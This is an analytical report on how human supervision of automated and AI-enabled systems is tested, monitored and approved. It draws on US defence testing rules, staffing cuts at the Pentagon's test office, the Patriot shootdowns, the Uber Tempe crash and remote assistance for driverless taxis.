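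The sensor system crashed repeatedly, and each restart took about 20 minutes. DOT&E thought that immature software had probably contributed, along with an unusual division of control in which the Australians commanded the radar directly while the American ground station ran the cameras. Engineers and operators from three manufacturers sat in the control station on every flight. DOT&E concluded that it was difficult to extract operational data from the deployment that applied to the Air Force's own version and methods. This report classes the deployment as a field exercise, even though a military test agency took part.

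### Testing human and machine together

The published summaries for Predator and Global Hawk do not give how often operators noticed or corrected faults. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, now requires operational testers of autonomous and AI-enabled systems to examine this. The table lists the manual's main topics on people and machines, with an example of how the coastguard might test each one.

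| What testers must evaluate | A possible test with the coastguard's aircraft |
|---|---|
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Ask officers what an aircraft will do next, first in clear weather and then in fog too thick for its camera |
| Whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission | Freeze a camera image without an alert, and time the officer's report and correction |
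| Confidence between the user and the system | Compare how often officers accept the software's sightings with how often the sightings are right |
| Usability | Have officers do their full job on the console, and record where they make errors or get stuck |
| Instructions and resources for users | Give officers only the standard course and the printed manual |
| Effectiveness of people and machines as a team | Compare the boats that officers find using the aircraft with those found by an ordinary search |

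The test plan must include a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team, and testers must look for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. This is a clear improvement on the Predator test, in which human factors appeared mostly as a list of complaints.

The manual still leaves a lot to the individual test team. It sets no minimum number of unexpected behaviours to stage and no time limit for reacting to them. It requires an evaluation of "the existence of confidence" between user and system, a criterion that an officer's complete trust in a faulty camera would meet. Its list of human-machine topics also includes workload, but defines it as how much work the system can handle. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but to inform development. A test team could cover every topic on the list without measuring how busy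 the operator was.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. Supervised learning is unrelated to supervisory control. The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature, but it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026.

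The exclusion matters for supervised fleets. If the coastguard's aircraft recognised boats with a model trained on labelled photographs, the manual would cover that model. It would not cover a language model that the console used to turn an officer's spoken request into three flight plans, even though a misunderstanding there could send all three aircraft to the wrong place. Such a system would still need an operational test under the department's general rules in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), but its testers would have to devise the AI-specific methods themselves.

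### How many interventions a test needs

Suppose the coastguard wants to claim that its officers correct a straying aircraft in time on at least 95% of occasions. For 95% confidence, the number of successes in a row that they need, n, comes from the same calculation that gave about 3,000 stops for a limit of one failure in 1,000:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

Demonstrating a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence requires 59 trials without a failure. Demonstrating a rate of at least 99% requires 299. If one trial fails, the required totals rise to 93 and 473.

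These are the smallest possible tests, and good operators will often fail them. Officers with a true success rate of 98% are well above the 95% standard, but their chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake is only 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer to them. Allowing up to four failures in 181 trials gives the 95% claim the same statistical support and raises these officers' chance of passing to about 70%.

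Faults that require intervention are rare, so waiting for them to occur takes many flight hours. The table is based on the assumptions that one such fault occurs every 20 flight hours and that the operators handle all of them correctly.

| Flying | Interventions | Success rate that testers could claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 181 hours (as in the Gray Eagle test of 2010) | 9 | At least 72% |
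| 287 hours (as with Global Hawk in Australia) | 14 | At least 81% |
| 1,180 hours | 59 | At least 95% |
| 5,980 hours | 299 | At least 99% |

Testers can reduce flying time by planting faults, but this makes officers more watchful than they would be in service. Reducing the number of trials is harder because the formula assumes that trials are independent. If six officers supply about ten trials each and one of them habitually ignores the oldest aircraft, the 59 results contain much less information than results from 59 different officers. Only an officer's first encounter with a silent fault is a fair test, so the coastguard would need 59 officers for trials of these faults.

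The claim also applies only to the mixture of conditions tested. To support the 95% claim separately for each of three kinds of fault, by day and by night, the coastguard would need 6 × 59 = 354 trials. Few organisations will pay for that, so it is sensible to run most of the trials where a failure would do the most harm and to report which combinations had few or none.

### When the software changes

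These numbers apply to one version of the system. Suppose officers complete 40 corrections without a failure on version 4 of the console software. The manufacturer then releases version 5, which changes the alert sound and the order in which waiting aircraft appear, and officers complete 19 more. Together these make up the 59 trials, but if the new alert has changed how officers respond, only the last 19 count, and those support a claim of about 85%.

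Testers could also give the older trials partial weight. Counting each as half a trial gives a total of 39 and supports a claim of about 93%. But this result depends on the weight of one half, which is a guess about how similar the two versions are. A test report should therefore state the number of trials on each version, so that readers can recalculate with a different weight.

Computers can rerun the machine's part of a test overnight after every update, and the Department of Defense wants its testers to automate as much as possible. A test with 59 officers can't be repeated that quickly. If the software changes weekly and the coastguard can stage only ten planted faults a week, it will never complete 59 trials on a single version.

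The coastguard therefore has to decide which updates affect the officer's job. A faster map display probably needs only automated checks. A new alert, or a change in what an aircraft does when it loses its radio link, needs new trials with officers. The need is less obvious for a better camera model that raises fewer false alarms, but officers may check its sightings less often as a result, and so miss more of the errors that remain.

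The Department of Defense requires each programme's managers to set their own criteria for triggering new operational testing after a system enters service. Test plans must explain when and how often developers retrain the models, including during a test, and must provide for monitoring changes in the system or its surroundings that might require another test. Testers are to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance deteriorates. Reverting is especially useful for supervision because it lets the coastguard withdraw version 5 while it finds out whether officers have started to miss things. But this helps only if somebody is measuring the officers' performance as well as the aircraft's.

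### Slow and late

Critics say that operational tests delay equipment that people need now, and that the results come too late to change anything. The Predator test is good evidence for the second complaint. Assessments from 1995 to 2000 had already identified major shortcomings that the test found again, because the developers had not corrected many of them. By early 2002, when DOT&E published its summary, the Air Force had bought all 12 systems it planned to have.

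The argument for fielding systems sooner is that waiting is dangerous too. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A coastguard that searches with two old helicopters while it tests its new aircraft for another year may lose people whom the new aircraft, though imperfect, would have found.

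Thomas Christie, the Director when DOT&E reported on Predator, agreed that testing should go faster but said people often used the complaint that it takes too long as an excuse to cut it. He blamed part of the problem on funding, because programmes had to pay for the upkeep of the test ranges as well as for their own tests. Managers therefore tested as little as they could, which made each remaining test more expensive. He wanted testers to release data almost as soon as they had it, and to report what a system could do at each stage instead of passing or failing it at the end. He also doubted that there would be time to fix a weapon after the troops had received it.

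DOT&E argued a few years later that buying systems before testing them makes faults more expensive to fix and gives forces equipment whose limits are unknown. Of the 14 systems it reported on before full-rate production in fiscal year 2004, two were not effective and seven were not suitable.

Both sides can agree on involving testers earlier. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's policies for the programmes that make up most of its weapons spending largely omitted this practice. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

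Involving testers early would suit supervision particularly well, because a tester who saw officers struggling with a handover procedure on a prototype could report it while the software was still easy to change. A test near the end is still needed, because only then do the final training course, manuals and staffing exist. To combine a fast purchase with thorough testing, the coastguard could put two aircraft per officer into service after a modest test and allow a third only when the evidence supports it.

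### The cut to the test office in 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support within seven days. In his memorandum he called some of the office's work redundant and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

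Accounts of the size of the cut differ because some count staff and others count authorised posts. A defence official said the office had 94 civilian and military staff, which means the order roughly halved it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or by about three quarters. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

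The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. GAO gives these figures for the units that oversee particular kinds of systems.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

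The air, naval and land units, which would normally oversee unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, together had 48 posts before the cut and 19 afterwards. The space and cyber units had regained 18 of their 24 posts. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That may be one reason the manual on autonomous systems still lacks procedures for generative AI, though no published account links the two.

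The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that each had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. For about two months they could not access test data because work had stopped at the contractor that managed it. The oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route, which staff feared the services might use to avoid operational testing.

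GAO found that shrinking the office had raised risk, but it found no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops as a result. Its evidence on workload came largely from the office's own staff, who had a stake in the findings. However, a year is a short time for such a case to appear, and the concern is about faults that nobody has documented.

The services' own agencies still run the tests. *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports former officials' views that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. A second opinion can matter a good deal for supervised systems. In the Predator case, the Air Force's testers and the Director's office looked at the same faults, but only the Director's office concluded that they made the system ineffective and unsuitable.

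The public has also lost easy access to the results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared in March, but on 30 July the office removed the links to its annual reports going back 25 years. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to identify American weaknesses from the reports. The concern has some merit, since a list of what confuses a drone's operators would be useful to an enemy. But federal law requires an unclassified version, and the office can already put sensitive findings in a classified annex, as it did in 2002. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived copies of the reports.

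## What systems in service have shown

Systems stay in service for years after their last test, often with new software, new crews and tasks that the testers never tried. After a serious accident, investigators can often obtain logs, videos and interviews that outsiders never see, so their reports are some of the most detailed public evidence about how people supervise these systems.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

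The US Army had operated Patriot for almost twenty years when it took the system into Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, its main target. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

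Warnings had come from both exercises and tests. Aircraft prove that they are friendly by answering a coded radio query, and many training exercises had shown that this worked poorly. The Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a study of the human side of the shootdowns, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that a series of operational tests had found that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. He found that the developers had not fully corrected the fault and that the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

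During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its software mistook the aircraft for a radar-homing missile. The crew could veto the engagement but had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army had trained them to trust the software, and their battery's poor links to other radars left them little to check it against.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a precaution contributed to the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any missile was fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was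 ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the expected position, and its seeker picked out the F/A-18 instead.

An Army board recommended a reprimand on the grounds that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this reasoning hindsight. The evidence may well have been on the displays, but the officer first had to realise that an order to prepare had caused a launch.

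Supervising Patriot had also gradually become a different job, without anyone treating it as one. When the Army first fielded the system, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for manual control, while reducing the crews' training and experience. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft "have atrophied" over 12 years of concentrating on missiles. Evaluators kept using the methods they had used for a manually controlled system. When they recorded human errors, others on the programme tended to classify them as training problems to fix later, and mostly left them unfixed.

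After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without Air Force permission. That made the aircraft safer, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The Army later added more checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Yet in a test of new software written partly to fix these faults, crews made similar mistakes far too often. The request to release that software mostly omitted the human problems.

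Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. People remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't. However, the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the crews' trust in the software. Neither wants to abolish the automation, and Hawley accepts that crews need it against a mass missile attack, when people deciding shot by shot would be overwhelmed.

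### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, a division of Uber was testing self-driving software in modified Volvos, each supervised by one employee in the driver's seat who was to watch the road and take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The following timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

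| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding the record of her movement at each change |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and, by design, holds off braking for one second without alerting the operator |
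| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking when its software was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the Volvo system alone would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

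An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car. The NTSB found a clear line of sight to the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, with the braking capability police measured for the car, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 52 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in 2.6 seconds. That left three seconds to recognise the danger. The software's alert did not help, and even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for a full stop.

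Uber tested the operator before giving her the job. She completed a three-week course, and the company's standard training included a closed track with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, followed by a written test and a driving test. But trainees on a track expect a dummy to appear. By the night of the crash, the operator had driven the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads that evening. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened 23 minutes later. Nothing went wrong that first time, so her experience gave her no reason to think the habit was dangerous.

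Uber could have learned of the operator's phone use from a camera that filmed her in the car, but managers seldom watched the video and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. In less than a year, these rare checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video, and in late 2017 she had received a performance award.

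Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's cars carried a second employee, who took notes on the software's behaviour. Uber then gave the note-taking to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. The tablet reduced the work, but the second employee had also helped the driver keep watch.

The crash is evidence about supervision even though the operator broke the rules. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of growing complacent about automation and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing causes. Uber knew of 18 offenders and had good reason to expect more. A supervisor who is reliable only while obeying a rule that colleagues regularly break is a weak safeguard, and the developer has to test for that as it would for a faulty sensor.

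When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### One pilot for several Predators

A Predator drone crew normally has a pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the cameras. In the mid-2000s the US Air Force introduced a ground station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators, each with its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people instead of eight.

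The arrangement suited aircraft that were in transit or circling over a quiet area. It worked badly when one of them had to follow a moving vehicle or fire a missile, because that took all of the pilot's attention and someone else had to take over the others. Predator's operational test in 2000 had given an early sign of this problem, when controlling an extra aircraft during a handover required an extra pilot.

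Suppose one pilot supervises four aircraft, and each needs the pilot's full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least one aircraft then needs it 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the time. That is about eight hours a day when the pilot can't attend to the other three. Two or more need it at once about 5% of the time, or 75 minutes a day.

Having one pilot fly several Predators never became normal practice. Sharing the same number of pilots among all the aircraft is a better use of them, because a spare pilot can then help whichever aircraft has a problem. In 2010, Chen and colleagues suggested that battlefields with hundreds of unmanned vehicles might need methods like those of a call centre. Driverless taxi companies have since built similar systems.

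### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request for advice to a person in a distant office. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. A day later, an official of Waymo, which runs the largest of these taxi services, told a Senate hearing that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that spring, gives the companies' answers.

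All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, but Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. This ratio is not a fan-out of 43, because the staff work as a pool, answering one request at a time from any vehicle, and don't watch the vehicles between requests. Some of the 3,000 vehicles will also be charging or parked at any given moment.

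Staffing limits how much human help each ride can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides in that time, so each ride gets at most 106 seconds of staff time on average. If the staff were busy 70% of the time and a request took 30 seconds, they could handle about two and a half requests per ride. If a request took five minutes, they could handle only one for every four rides. Waymo's published figures are consistent with either case, though a vehicle that needs help more than twice per ride is very different from one that needs it once every four rides.

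The companies have some reasonable arguments for withholding the frequency. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that its vehicles resolve most of their requests themselves before anybody answers, so a raw count would exaggerate their dependence. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility called the figures confidential in its letter and warned that they are not comparable between companies. Publishing a count might also put a company under pressure to make its vehicles request help less often, which could be dangerous. But nobody outside the companies can judge whether 70 people are enough without knowing how many requests they get. Motional came closest to giving a trend when it reported in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but the total number of interactions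 could have risen.

Markey asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help, including the worst case. Most of the figures he received were network delays, in milliseconds. A dash means that his report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | – |
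| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 from US offices, 250 from the Philippines | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

These delays matter less if the vehicle has already stopped, as Motional says it usually has. Markey cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice. The research applies most directly to Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay. With a delay of 300 milliseconds each way, a car at that speed would travel 2.7 metres before the driver's response to an obstacle could reach it, not counting the driver's reaction time.

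A person usually takes much longer to read the scene and answer than the network takes to carry the messages. Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds". It does not give the worst case, which matters more than the average when many cars send requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights and sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding. The company said afterwards that the requests had piled up and that some late answers had added to the congestion.

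In at least one incident, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. The case shows that a vehicle cannot be relied on to catch its supervisor's mistakes, at least when it has asked for help because it was unsure. Markey asks in his report whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether the images were out of date, but has no answer to either question.

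Work schedules vary by company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. At May Mobility, a shift lasts seven hours and 45 minutes, with ten minutes' rest after every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's staff spend about seven and a half hours a shift at their screens. None of these companies published error rates by hour of the shift, so there is no way to tell which schedule is better.

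This kind of assistance also leaves out one of the supervisor's main tasks, since Waymo says its staff do not monitor vehicles to spot when help is needed. A car that has misread a scene but whose software reports no uncertainty will therefore not call for help. The queueing models had the same weakness with the aircraft whose camera had iced over.

Delivery drones resemble the coastguard's aircraft more closely than taxis do, but Markey's inquiry covered only road vehicles, so it produced no comparable figures for drones. Regulators limit how many drones one pilot may supervise, but those limits don't show how often or how quickly pilots intervene. Figures from taxis would be a poor substitute, because a car that needs help can often pull over and wait, while a drone can wait only until its battery runs out.

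### Why service records mislead

Service records include events too rare to expect in a test, but how common they look depends on what they are counted against. The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to 18% of the 11 engagements by US units, or one for every 20,500 of the 41,000 friendly flights during the campaign. At the second rate, a test would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights for a 95% chance of seeing even one shootdown. Earlier tests did, however, find the misclassifications that led to the shootdowns.

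A long record without a death can also be weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole loop. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower death rate. Uber's total was about 0.2% of that. Waymo's fleet, which covers about four million miles a week, would need more than a year, and its software would change many times in that period. Whether the early miles still count depends on how much changed, as with the trials of the coastguard's console.

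Service records seldom have a comparison group. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. That is strong evidence about the whole service, but it doesn't show how much the remote staff contributed. To measure that, Waymo would have to vary the number of remote staff or their tools and compare the results, as Robinson and colleagues did when they ran search robots with and without an operator's help.

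The first account of an accident often focuses on the person nearest to it. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. A database that recorded only the Navy's initial finding would list the accident as human error, and designers would not learn from it about the software problems.

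Violation counts can also be too low when a company rarely checks for violations. Uber's occasional checks caught 18 operators using their phones. A company that checked ten times as often would probably have caught more and had a worse record, although its cars would have been safer.

### Monitoring at the highest human readiness level

The driverless vehicle companies already do part of the monitoring that HRL 9 requires. Aurora records each remote session under the worker's ID, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. May Mobility records its staff's screens, searches its database for sessions that somebody could have handled better, and turns those sessions into training simulations. All these records start when a vehicle asks for help or a person opens a session, so they omit cases in which a vehicle needed help and nobody noticed.

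For the coastguard, a fuller record would look like this.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Flying hours, with the software version, weather and number of aircraft per officer | How often problems occur for a given amount of use |
| Each request for help, when an officer began to deal with it and when the aircraft got its answer | Queues, and especially the longest waits |
| Interventions that no alert had prompted | Whether officers are still watching |
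| Faults that someone found only after the flight | What the officers missed |
| Time into the shift, last break and other duties at that moment | Fatigue and distraction |
| Departures from procedure, including harmless ones | Drift, before it causes an accident |

Finding the missed faults takes deliberate effort. If camera faults without an alert occur once in 200 flying hours and the coastguard flies 10,000 hours a year, there will be about 50 a year. Staff who review a random 5% of the recordings will find two or three. A program that checks every recording for frozen or blurred images would find most of the 50 at little cost, and staff could then look up what the officer did at the time.

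The coastguard can also plant faults during real work. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding images of fictional weapons to the scans of bags that screeners inspect. At sea, the console could show a frozen image from one aircraft, then restore the live picture after two minutes if the officer has not reacted. The coastguard should do this only when a short gap in coverage is harmless, and the aircraft should search that stretch again. Officers will know that such tests happen, which may keep them more alert, a benefit as long as the tests continue.

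The more tests a service runs, the sooner it can detect a decline. Suppose officers normally catch 90% of planted faults and the rate falls to 75%. With 40 officers and one planted fault each per month, chance alone moves the monthly rate by about five percentage points, so a 15-point drop stands out within a month or so. With ten officers, collecting the same evidence would take about four months. A small service therefore has to test each officer more often or accept learning of a decline late.

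Monitoring has drawbacks for the people it covers. Officers who expect punishment for every missed fault may stop reporting their own mistakes, and those reports are often the only source of information about near misses. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. When an audit shows a gap in a worker's knowledge, Tesla takes the worker off duty for coaching and then returns them to work. The coastguard could go further and keep the results of planted faults out of individual appraisals, using them only to decide whether to change the console, the training or the number of aircraft per officer.

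## How buyers and regulators decide that supervision is ready

A buyer or regulator has to approve a system before it can have a service record. For a large American weapon programme, approval comes in stages over several years, with different rules on evidence at each stage. Civil regulators more often rule on a company's application to operate, and then check how it runs its business.

### Before full development

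Large programmes usually go through a technology readiness assessment before full development starts. An independent team lists the system's critical technologies, rates each from TRL 1 to 9 on the test evidence and reports to the managers, who can go ahead, wait or pay for more work on the weakest. GAO's 2020 guide to these assessments defines a technology as critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way.

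The phrase about new uses matters for supervision. A drone and its console may each have been in service for years, but a project that gives one operator eight drones instead of one uses both in a new way. A team that lists only new hardware would find nothing critical in such a project, and could pass it without looking at the operator's job.

The Pentagon usually wants critical technologies at TRL 6 (a prototype in a relevant environment) by Milestone B, the decision to begin full development. GAO has long argued for TRL 7 (a prototype in an operational environment), because a developer who finds a basic fault after Milestone B has already signed contracts and settled much of the design. The swarms at Fort Campbell would have met the Pentagon's threshold, although their only operators had helped to build them.

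The Pentagon must report the human readiness level (HRL) of its major programmes but has announced no minimum, so human readiness now only informs this decision. A programme manager could therefore reach Milestone B at TRL 6 and HRL 3, which the draft standard's matrix rates as very high risk, and proceed without breaking any rule. A buyer who wanted more could reasonably ask for HRL 6 at Milestone B, since it can be demonstrated in a high-fidelity simulator before the vehicles are finished.

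### Before full-rate production

For major programmes, section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code forbids production beyond a low initial rate until the programme has completed its initial operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must also report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether its results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat.

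The law requires a completed test and a report, but the report does not have to be favourable. A Secretary can order full production of a system that the Director has called unsuitable, as long as Congress has received the Director's findings. A service can also buy much of its planned fleet during low-rate production. The Air Force had bought every Predator system it planned to have by the time the Director's office published its summary of the failed test.

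Production is an awkward trigger for testing supervised systems because the operator's job changes with the number of vehicles per operator, and a software update can change that number years after production ends. The ground station that let one pilot fly four Predators changed the job in this way. The law also does not apply to most purchases of small drones, which cost too little to count as major programmes.

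### The separate review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons need a further approval under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to the coastguard's aircraft.

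Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, so the first review, which covers the weapon's design, coincides with the decision on technology readiness.

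| Review | What the officials must verify about operators |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the weapon cannot keep to the time and area they intended, it stops or asks the operator for more input. |
| Before fielding | Somebody has demonstrated that the interface, procedures and training allow that judgment. Trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. Operators have adequate training on the limits of the autonomy, and use it. |

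The fielding review is stricter because it requires a demonstration instead of a plan. But the directive sets no figure for how quickly operators must react, how many weapons one person may supervise, or how often operators must catch a mistaken target. It doesn't define appropriate judgment either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* attributes this to a deliberate choice, which American diplomats explained in 2016 by saying that the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a crew facing incoming missiles has seconds while a crew hunting a parked launcher may have an hour. Still, reviewers could set a figure for each case from the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A team could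 work out how many seconds that leaves for a particular weapon and then time real crews.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend staffed sites against sudden or massed attacks and engage equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles appears to qualify. The exemption is reasonable because nobody can approve every shot during a mass attack, but it also means that Patriot, which has one of the best-documented records of poor supervision, might never come before these officials. Exempt weapons still need realistic developmental and operational testing, which the directive requires for every system it covers.

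The same hardware can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is set up. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who can step in. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to approve each engagement. Switching from approval to a veto might take only a software setting, but it changes what the operator has to do and what evidence a buyer needs. The directive partly addresses this. A weapon with any mode meant to act autonomously cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, and commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption.

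The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The list does not include the interface, the operators' training or the number of weapons per operator. If a unit went from four armed drones per operator to eight, the rule might apply only if officials called that a change of mission. The directive does require tests of changes made after initial operational testing, but mainly to confirm that critical safety features still work.

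The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update of the directive to January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The annual review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual revision could add better questions about operators or remove the existing ones. The order mentions keeping pace with AI. In a letter about the coming update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy might trick a weapon into firing on friendly forces.

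American targeting doctrine is also moving from approval towards monitoring. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes an April 2026 revision that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If monitoring replaces approval, tests of whether operators notice errors in time will matter more.

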